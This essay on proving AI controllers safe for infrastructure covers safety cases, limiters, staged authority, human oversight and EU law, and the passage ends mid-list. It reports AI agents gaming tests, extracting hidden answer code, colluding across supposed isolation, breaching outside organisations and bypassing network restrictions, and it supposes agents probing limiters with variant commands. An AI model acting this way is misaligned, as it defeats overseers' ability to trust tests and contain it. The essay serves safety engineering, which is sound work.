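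Some safety engineers reject such numbers. According to Littlewood and Strigini, these critics think nobody can put a probability on design faults and that asking suppliers for one invites self-deception. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the top level but concedes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper by safety engineers. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a calculation is useful if it exposes weak grounds for confidence. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what can be proved, because that depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect.

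A better objection is that human crews have never demonstrated a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ either. Where people do a job badly, as Littlewood and Strigini suggest with the example of robotic surgery, an AI system could improve on them with a failure rate that is quite easy to demonstrate. The comparison depends on knowing how often the present service fails. It favours AI where staff often make mistakes, but much less so in a transmission control room that has gone decades without a major blackout.

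### Task horizons measure something else

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is METR's task horizon. METR has more than a hundred tasks, largely in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times human experts on most of them. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the humans needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can run unattended, though it is easy to mistake for a reliability figure.

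In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people about 14.5 hours with 50% success, and tasks that take about one hour with 80% success. In March, METR corrected the first figure to about 12 hours. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, after the newest models reached the limit of what those tasks can measure.

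The drop from 14.5 hours to one is instructive. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls off. The two February figures make *k* about 0.53. Extended to 99% success, the same curve would give a horizon of about nine seconds. METR does not publish such a figure, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. It does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the others. Still, 99% success is a long way from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

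The units also differ, since a task horizon is based on the chance of finishing a task, while IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour. Suppose an agent does one task an hour and fails at one in five, which is 0.2 failures an hour. To meet even the loosest limit in the standard, no more than one in 20,000 of those failures could be dangerous. That may be true of an agent that writes reports, but it is much less likely for one that controls pumps. A task horizon cannot show whether it is true, because it counts harmless and dangerous failures alike. It also counts a finished task as a success even if the agent did damage along the way.

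Agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored automatically. The Russian technology site iXBT reported OpenAI's published figures for its own research staff in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

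The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures prove the benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He is probably right about the agents' current level of ability. The trend in their ability is harder to judge because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A utility would have to measure success on its own work, and the figures of 79% and 25% suggest that it should measure each task separately.

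### When test results do not carry over

All these calculations assume that the system behaves in service as it did in the test. This is reasonable for a relay, which responds to a current in the same way whether or not it is being tested. A general AI system may recognise a test from details such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a conveniently timed crisis, and could then behave differently from how it would in service. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

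A system that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use can badly mislead regulators. In 2015, US authorities announced that Volkswagen diesels contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI system could develop a similar difference through training if it was rewarded for careful behaviour in settings that looked like tests and nobody checked its behaviour elsewhere.

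Suppose a system runs for 300,000 hours without a failure, but recognises 90% of those hours as a test and behaves more carefully in them. Only the other 30,000 hours are evidence about normal service, so the rule of three's 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. In practice the engineers would not know how many hours the system had recognised as a test, or which ones, and more testing of the same kind would not help them find out.

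A system can also pass by exploiting the test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. An agent running a pumping station could similarly clear the pressure alarm without correcting the pressure.

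Tests inside the real service are harder for an AI system to detect than artificial ones. Engineers can feed the system live readings, or replay last winter's, and compare its behaviour with how it behaved in the laboratory. If the behaviour differs, they should discount the laboratory hours. Matching behaviour removes one reason for doubt, but the system might still detect that its commands are not reaching any equipment.

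### The incidents of 2026

Several AI systems exceeded their limits in 2026 while their developers were testing or training them. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

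METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR's best explanation was that the agents were trying to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

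Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. Malicious software that one model published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

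On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also abandoned the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

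None of these incidents happened in a utility or a bank, and in two of the cases the developers were testing the agents' ability to hack. The incidents can't be used to estimate how often an AI system running a substation would fail. Human error also played a part, since Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. But isolation failed at companies with more expertise than almost any utility has, so it could also fail for an owner who plans to test an agent "in isolation". The test needs the same restrictions on the agent's available actions and permissions as the deployment, with limits that hold even if the agent ignores its instructions.

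### Safety cases

No owner can test a controller for 34,000 years, so evidence for a serious deployment has to come from several kinds of source. Engineers set out this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For an AI system that sends switching commands, the main claim might be that it will cause no more than one blackout in a given number of years. Engineers split this into smaller claims, such as that the system rarely sends a dangerous command, that other equipment blocks any it does send, and that the crew can take over. They support each claim with test records, design analysis or experience in service, and state its assumptions.

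The assumptions often matter more than the test results. Let *A* be the assumption that the tests resemble real service. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious method, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false:

chance of failure ≤ chance of failure if *A* holds + chance that *A* is false

Suppose the tests support a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous failure in a year, and the reviewers are 95% sure of *A*. The total risk is about 5%, nearly all of it from the doubt about *A*. Ten times as much testing would lower it only from 5.01% to 5.001%. The money would be better spent on finding out whether the system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

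Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several pieces of weak evidence strengthens a case only modestly. A good development record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but the improvement falls well short of what the most demanding targets need. They also complained that engineers usually combine such evidence informally and unconvincingly. A safety case at least records the weak step in writing, so a reviewer can challenge it.

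The supplier normally writes the case and wants it to succeed, so the reviewer's independence matters. It also matters how well the evidence fits the use. Over ten business days, METR (2026) used five capability tests and other evidence to judge how far Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. METR did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims and behaviour match what people intend, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. An AI laboratory may find that evaluation useful, and a grid company could cite it as evidence of general competence, but it would hardly support a claim about circuit breakers.

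### Independent limiters

Engineers can also fit an independent limiter, so that nobody has to prove the AI system itself safe to such extreme levels. On a pump, for example, the limiter reads the pressure from its own sensor and blocks any command that would raise the pressure above a set maximum. Littlewood and Strigini describe an older use of this idea in British nuclear guidelines, which never credit safety software with a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands and therefore rely on separate, redundant protection.

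The saving in evidence is enormous. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. To prove that for the AI system alone would take 30 million clean hours. Now suppose the AI system sends a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours and the limiter misses at most one such command in 10,000. If the two are independent, the combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ an hour

By the rule of three, supporting the first figure takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months. The second takes 30,000 test commands without a miss, which engineers can run through a limiter on a bench. If both tests succeed, we can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. This shifts the burden of proof from a model that nobody can fully inspect to a device with perhaps three inputs and one threshold.

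The multiplication fails if the AI system tends to send the commands that the limiter misses. This would rarely happen by chance, but an agent whose command is blocked may try variations until one gets through, and the Hugging Face attack is a reason to take that risk seriously. A blocked command should therefore do more than produce an error message. For example, it can switch the plant to its fallback mode until a person has looked at what happened. The AI system should also be unable to change the limiter's settings or supply its readings.

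A limiter works only for harms that engineers can write as bounds on measured quantities, such as pressure, current, data-centre cooling temperatures or the size of a trade. Nobody can write such a bound for a misleading intelligence assessment or an evacuation order that comes too late. Some damage comes from a series of commands that are each within bounds, such as several small reductions in reserve power. Because a limiter works by blocking commands, it also cannot supply one that the AI system failed to send. A limiter can usually make a chemical reactor safe by shutting it down, but shutting off a hospital's electricity supply would itself be an accident.

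### Staged authority

An owner cannot responsibly collect four months of evidence by giving the AI system control on the first day. Staged authority lets the owner collect evidence at one level of risk before moving to the next. The table shows what a grid company might write down for a system that plans and carries out switching. The thresholds are invented, and a real company would derive them from the harm an error could do.

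| Stage | What the system does | Move up when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Makes decisions that nobody carries out | 3,000 decisions contain no dangerous error, and the trial has included a winter | The system attempts anything outside its permissions: stop the trial |
| Advice | Recommends plans that operators carry out | Six months pass without a dangerous recommendation, and operators catch faults that trainers plant | A dangerous recommendation appears |
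| Approved action | Sends commands after an operator confirms | 3,000 hours pass without a dangerous command, and the limiter passes 30,000 tests | The system sends a command that differs from the approved one |
| Bounded action | Acts alone within limits that separate equipment enforces | No further stage | The limiter blocks more than three commands in a month |

Shadow running is cheap and safe, and it uses real inputs. Its weakness is that nobody carries out the system's decisions, so it is never tested on their consequences. If the system would have opened a breaker at noon and the operators did not, the grid conditions it sees at one o'clock reflect their choice. Engineers can simulate what would have happened if the breaker had been opened, but the simulation may be inaccurate. When the system advises operators or acts with their approval, its choices can affect the real grid, but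 the results depend on how well people review those choices, and human reviewers have limits.

The last figure in the table comes from the limiter example. If the AI system sends one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, as estimated, the limiter should block fewer than one a month on average. If it blocks more than three in a month, the estimate is probably wrong, because that would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of months. The log of blocked commands lets the company check this important number in its safety case while the limiter is still preventing harm.

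Managers should settle the criteria for moving back before the system starts work. By the time something goes wrong, the company may have reassigned staff and promised savings, and it will be easy to call the error a special case. After one dangerous failure in *n* hours, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, compared with 3/*n* after none, so the company needs over 50% more hours to support its original claim, even if it leaves the system unchanged. If it installs a new model to fix the problem, the old hours no longer count and the new model should start in shadow running.

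Some deployments will go ahead with less evidence than engineers would like. Littlewood and Strigini accept that an owner may set looser requirements early in a system's life, provided everyone treats this as a decision about acceptable risk and nobody overstates the technical evidence to justify it. In a public service, that decision belongs with the regulator or elected officials as well as the supplier. The regulator or officials can approve a short period of use, limit the system to a district where crews can restore supply quickly, and require a new decision before the supplier extends the period or the area.

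## When human oversight works and when it fails

A grid company that hands authority to an AI system in stages relies on its operators to catch bad switching plans until it lets the system act alone. Whether they can catch them depends on what the company asks them to do, how much time they have and how often the system is wrong.

### Approving, supervising and auditing

Once an AI system does more than advise, people's role depends on how much is delegated to it. An approver confirms each action, a supervisor can veto or stop what the system does, and an auditor sets goals and limits in advance and later checks what happened. Engineers describe these roles as in the loop, on the loop and over the loop, respectively.

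When a person has to approve decisions, the system must wait for them, as in the grid example. A supervisor doesn't delay the system but has to notice errors without being prompted. An auditor can cover any number of decisions, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that auditors learn of harm to individuals late.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes different human oversight roles for different kinds of work in critical infrastructure. People would approve the steps that restore a service after a failure, because an error there could do major harm. They would supervise steady operation and predictive maintenance. In a disaster or a large cyberattack, they would set the goals and limits, because someone has to answer for the political and ethical trade-offs. They would not be involved in low-risk tasks or in tasks where people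 are physically too slow, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds.

This plan gives people the most responsibility when they are under the most stress. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and information overload narrow attention and worsen judgement, and they want heavy investment in simulator training. Without that training, a crew that normally only supervises would take command for the first time during a crisis.

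### Whether people have time to intervene

A veto is useful only if people can exercise it before the harm occurs:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Suppose a pipe below a water tank starts to leak, and the water will reach electrical equipment in 20 minutes. The falling tank level sets off an alarm after three minutes. The operator takes six minutes to find the cause and four to close a valve. That makes 13 minutes, so the operator has seven to spare.

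An AI controller in charge of the level would pump in more water to replace what leaks out. The level would stay normal, and the alarm would sound only after 12 minutes, when the pump could no longer keep up. The operator would close the valve after 22 minutes, which is too late. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) described how automatic control can hide a failure in this way. She wanted the automatic equipment to also detect unusual movements, which here would mean an alarm that sounds when the pump is working unusually hard.

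Six minutes to find the cause may also be optimistic. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called over by an alarm has had no such preparation. Even if the average response takes 13 minutes, the veto fails for one leak in ten if one response in ten takes 25. An owner should therefore time unannounced drills, including some at night, and plan for the slow responses.

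Some failures develop within seconds and without warning, too fast for people to intervene. Bainbridge's rule was that a plant prone to such failures needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The same rule suits AI control. If people would not have time to intervene, the owner needs an independent limiter or should not deploy the system.

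If a proper check takes five minutes, the grid system that switches two minutes after announcing its plan fails the condition, because the operator can object only on instinct.

### How many reviewers the work needs

The length of a working day limits how many decisions a reviewer can approve. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision can handle 240 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, its owner needs 42 reviewers on duty each day and has to employ 59 if each works five days in seven. If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer can handle 96 decisions and the owner needs 105 reviewers on duty each day.

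An owner who can afford only ten reviewers can have them check fewer decisions or spend less time on each. The ten have 4,800 minutes between them, which allows 29 seconds per decision if they check every one. The second option is tempting because a human still signs every decision.

Checking a random sample is more honest. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day, a 5% sample is 500, which three reviewers can manage. But if 50 of the 10,000 are wrong, the sample will contain only two or three of those errors on average, so even perfect reviewers would let 47 or 48 through each day.

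Sampling works much better against a fault that repeats. If reviewers check a share *s* of decisions and a fault affects *k* of them, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If reviewers check a random 5% of decisions and 60 decisions are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 95%. The owner can then find the rest and correct those that are reversible. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect that a system has gone wrong, but it does little to protect the person affected by any single decision.

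The sensible compromise is to review every irreversible decision and a sample of the rest. If 400 of the 10,000 decisions are irreversible, reviewing those and 5% of the others takes 880 reviews, which would require four reviewers. The AI system under review should not sort the decisions, because a dangerous one that it misclassifies as harmless would probably escape review.

### What happens to people who mostly watch

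These calculations assume reviewers are as alert for the 240th decision as for the first. Bainbridge doubted that people could work like this, citing vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Keeping a log does not solve the problem either, since operators can write down numbers without taking them in.

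Designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge's central irony is that automation also removes the practice operators need to take over. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed changes, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around its target. After months of watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and will have to take over just when the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

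Monitoring also has a logical difficulty. The owner installs the automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the calculations at the computer's speed and can judge only whether a result seems acceptable. That judgment is harder with language models, because their mistakes often look as complete and plausible as their correct answers.

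Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, need not come from laziness. Suppose a reviewer judges yes-or-no cases correctly 95% of the time, the AI system is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 6% of cases, and the system is right in 84% of those. A reviewer who always defers to the system will be right more often than one who always overrules it, but will catch none of its errors. The owner should treat each disagreement as a reason to look more closely at the case, regardless of which is usually right. This works only if reviewers form their own view before they see the system's output.

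*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes how operators who have little to do lose skill, miss signals and intervene badly, and how managers can make this worse by automating more in response. One of its examples is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which has a history of friendly fire. After an investigation, the Army admitted that training standards were missing and that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking.

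Tsamados and colleagues propose teaming, in which people share the work with AI systems in real time instead of only supervising them. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where that is impossible. Both remedies give up some of the savings that made automation attractive. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might require the most spending on operator training.

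She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Trainers can avoid this by planting faults in a simulator instead, although operators in a drill already know to look for trouble.

### An experiment with a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues measured how well people catch an AI agent's mistakes. Their 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote a function, which the participant could read, edit, run or ask about before handing it in. Each participant received two correct functions, two with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a silent fault, meaning that the function passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants were told in the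 instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent faults with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five, so their confidence was almost useless as a warning. Beginners caught 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, but people who had used AI agents more did no better.

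Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the gap does not prove that slower reviewers catch more faults. But if each decision did need 10.8 minutes, a reviewer could check 44 in a shift, and checking 10,000 a day would take 228 reviewers.

A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they caught 51% of silent faults, up from 28%, although practice may explain part of the increase.

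The 39% catch rate doesn't transfer directly to a control room. Trained operators know their network far better than these participants knew the code. But a third of the participants' tasks contained a silent fault, while operators who supervise a good system will see long runs of correct output. If one success is enough to lower people's guard, a thousand could lower it much further. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI system that is usually right, also found that it is hard to give these people useful help.

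The same participants readily dealt with faults that made the checks fail. This supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. People are better at deciding what to do about a problem than at finding one in work that looks fine, so a utility gets more from its operators if separate equipment detects the problems.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control requires more than the ability to stop a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises two conditions for it that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out. The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. The tracing condition is that its behaviour can be traced to a person who understood and could influence it, so that somebody is responsible.

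An operator may be able to stop an AI-run pumping station without knowing how the system chooses its pressures. If the company decides that supplying the hospital now matters more than saving energy, the tracking condition requires the pumps to run differently. The stop button cannot make that change, because it only ends whatever the system is doing. If the designers built in a way to change priorities, the system meets the condition, but the button does not contribute to that.

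This operator does not meet the tracing condition, because they could influence the system but did not understand it well enough to know when to intervene. An engineer elsewhere might meet it by understanding the system and having the authority to change it. If the engineer has the understanding but only the operator has the authority, neither meets the condition.

Neither condition requires a person in the loop. A protective relay can satisfy both, because engineers chose what trips it, understand its threshold and can change it. A general AI system could fail both even if a person approves every action. How much understanding is enough is debatable, since no pilot understands every line of an autopilot's software. A reasonable minimum is that the person overseeing the system can tell when it is likely to go wrong and what will happen if they stop it. If nobody can, including the developer,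 the owner should reduce the system's authority rather than add another stop button.

### What EU law requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The people in charge must be able to:

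- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 requires operators to understand the system and be able to override it, which is close to what the tracing condition requires. An operator who has only a stop button would not satisfy it. The phrase "safe state" also matters, because some services, such as a hospital's electricity supply, cannot be stopped safely.

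Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum workload, no minimum time to intervene and no share of errors that overseers must catch. For remote biometric identification only, it requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants not to rely on the checks, and most of the silent faults still got through. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. The provider designs the screen, but the organisation decides how many cases an operator must clear in a shift.

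Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. For infrastructure, it covers AI systems that serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Recital 55* gives the reason, which is that a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers readers to draft guidelines, sorts examples:

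| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic it monitors | Yes |
| Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals | No |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage | No |

The Commission excludes the outage warning from the high-risk category because it is one precaution among several and a false warning causes no outage. But a missed warning could contribute to an outage if operators have come to rely on the tool and stopped looking for themselves. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, but not if it only flags anomalies for an operator to check. This distinction is hard to apply because in many control rooms the same tool would do both.

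The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tried to clarify which systems count as safety components. Systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, no longer count. A system does count if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its provider calls it, so some advisory tools could still be included.

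None of these duties binds infrastructure operators yet. The Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Late technical standards were one reason. Providers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

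The EU AI Act does not cover military intelligence. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. Recital 24 bases this exclusion on the EU treaty and the role of international law in defence. The word "exclusively" could be disputed when an agency also does police work, and uncertainty is likely, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, because national and public security are hard to separate.

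### Whether required oversight makes poor systems acceptable

Critics argue that laws like this can do harm. If people cannot catch a system's errors, requiring a person to oversee it adds little safety but makes the system easier to approve. An agency can then buy a tool it would otherwise have rejected, and blame the overseer when it fails. A commentator in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people made every decision with access to a model's score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions because participants anchored on the number.

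Defenders can reply that the Act does not accept oversight as a substitute for a sound system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that high-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those measures. Repealing Article 14 would remove the duty to give overseers information and a way to intervene, without making them any better at catching errors.

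The reply is right about the text of the law, but it answers the critics only if somebody measures what the overseers catch. A regulator could require owners to test reviewers with planted faults, at the normal pace and staffing, and to report the results. If reviewers found 39 faults out of 100, the owner's safety case could credit them with removing 39% of such errors. An owner who needs a limiter that misses only one dangerous command in 10,000 cannot use a reviewer instead.

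## City traffic and city services

An AI system that ran a whole city would set traffic signals, hold or reroute buses and trains, choose which ambulance answers a call, decide what street cameras record, and grant or refuse permits and benefit claims. An independent limiter can stop a junction from showing green in two conflicting directions, but no such device can detect an unfair decision about somebody's benefits. A bad signal plan delays thousands of drivers by a minute or two each, while a wrongly refused benefit claim can leave a household unable to pay its rent, and officials may never learn of the mistake.

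### What city platforms already do

City Brain, which Alibaba developed for the Chinese city of Hangzhou, is the best-known attempt at a citywide platform. It began as a traffic pilot in 2016. In 2018, officials planned to feed it data from 26 urban management systems and from cameras watching every vehicle on the streets, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* (2018). The Hangzhou publicity bureau's *Hangzhou Eye episode 1* (2021) describes the platform's expansion from easing congestion to general city management. Version 3.0, from April 2025, incorporates the language model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Hangzhou City Brain 3.0*, a page on the technology research site Envisioning, though a language model can be part of the platform without having authority over traffic signals.

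Hangzhou credits City Brain with large gains. Emergency vehicles finished their missions seven minutes sooner on average, and within a year of the pilot's start the city went from being one of the three most congested in China to 48th place, according to China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018). Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* reports a fall from fifth in 2016 to 57th in 2018. These rankings are poor evidence of City Brain's effect, because a city also moves down the list when traffic gets worse elsewhere, and Hangzhou was extending its metro in the same years. Guo and Leong, in *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, found that average traffic efficiency improved in the pilots, but this doesn't show how much of the city-wide change City Brain caused.

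In *Subways and Road Congestion*, the economists Gu, Jiang and colleagues studied 45 subway line openings in China. To better separate the effect of a new line from other causes, they compared the change in speed on nearby roads with the change on other roads over the same period. Rush-hour speeds near a new line rose by about 4% in the first year.

Cities claim gains up to several times as large from retiming signals. In Shanghai, traffic speeds rose by 4.1% at more than 1,200 junctions, 14.3% on 15 busy road sections and 12% in five central areas, according to People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026), a state media report. The larger figures may be real, but cities tend to start where traffic has been unusually bad, and some of those places would have improved anyway.

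Amap, a Chinese mapping company, launched a signal system at nearly 100 Beijing junctions on 16 November 2026. Nine days later, People's Daily Online's *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026) reported that vehicles there spent 19.4% less time standing still, though the trial was very short. The delegation level looks low because the system proposes timings and the traffic authority applies them, but any real human judgement probably goes into the general rules rather than individual approvals. Outside the rush hour, the system adjusts timings about every 15 minutes. If every junction got a new proposal each time, one official would have to approve about 400 an hour, or one every nine seconds.

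Another Beijing system acts by itself, but within bounds so narrow that a single error wastes a few seconds of green light. At 19 junctions in the Haidian district, it lengthens the green by 1 to 15 seconds when traffic is heavy, according to People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026).

Some of this work may not require AI. Max Pressure is a simple rule that gives the green light to the traffic whose queue most exceeds the queue on the road it is entering. In *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025), which simulated a grid of 16 Hangzhou junctions, Max Pressure cut average travel time by 48% compared with fixed timings. Two controllers that learned by trial and error cut it by 45% and 4%. *CityLight* (2024) points out that real streets are messier than such grids, so cities should not expect a 48% cut in practice. Fixed timing is also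 a weak baseline, so a city that wants to know whether it needs an advanced system should compare that system with Max Pressure.

These calculations can also leave pedestrians too little time to cross. People's Daily Online illustrates Amap's method with a 100-second cycle. If 80% of the traffic is on the main road, the main road gets 80 seconds of green and the side road gets 20. Pedestrians cross the main road during the side road's green, but at 1.2 metres a second they need 21 seconds to cross a 25-metre road, so they would still be in front of the traffic when it starts moving. Signal controllers therefore need a minimum green time that no optimiser can shorten. Many also contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that sets the lights flashing if two conflicting directions get a green light at the same time.

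### MILTON, an imagined system that runs a state's roads

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented system, MILTON, to study what a general AI might do with a whole road network. MILTON is a government-owned AGI that manages road transport in one Australian state around 2050. Its goals are safety, efficiency, a cleaner environment and lower costs. It controls self-driving vehicles, road equipment, electronic signs and surveillance systems, on roads that ordinary drivers still use. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

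Six of the authors spent two days mapping how MILTON would work, drawing separate networks for tasks, actors and the information that passes between them. They divided five main tasks, such as monitoring the roads and managing public relations, into 37 smaller ones. People monitor only one of the five main tasks, managing the AI system itself. The 33 actors include MILTON, cyclists, police, insurers and phone apps, and the 41 pieces of information include traffic status, crash data and MILTON's plans.

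They measured how tightly each network hangs together by its density, the share of possible links that exist. For *n* tasks or actors with one-way links,

density = links / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The authors drew 15 of the 20 possible links between the five tasks, a density of 0.75. In a network like this, poor work on one task soon affects most of the others. If MILTON monitors the roads badly, it will also run them badly.

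In the broken-links method, an analyst then considers, for each link, what would happen if a given piece of information did not get through. One analyst did this for the whole map, a second reviewed the results, and the rest of the team discussed them until they agreed. The team found 363 risks, 141 of them between tasks and 222 between actors. The table gives the main consequences, and one risk can count in several rows.

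| Consequence | Between tasks | Between actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Less efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Damaged public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Harm to the environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Higher costs or a weaker economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |

One of these links should carry MILTON's plans to its human controllers. If it breaks, McLean and colleagues conclude, the controllers don't know what MILTON is about to do and cannot keep an appropriate level of control. An invented case fills in the steps:

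1. MILTON calculates that lorries are slowing a motorway and plans to send them through a suburb at night, starting on Monday.
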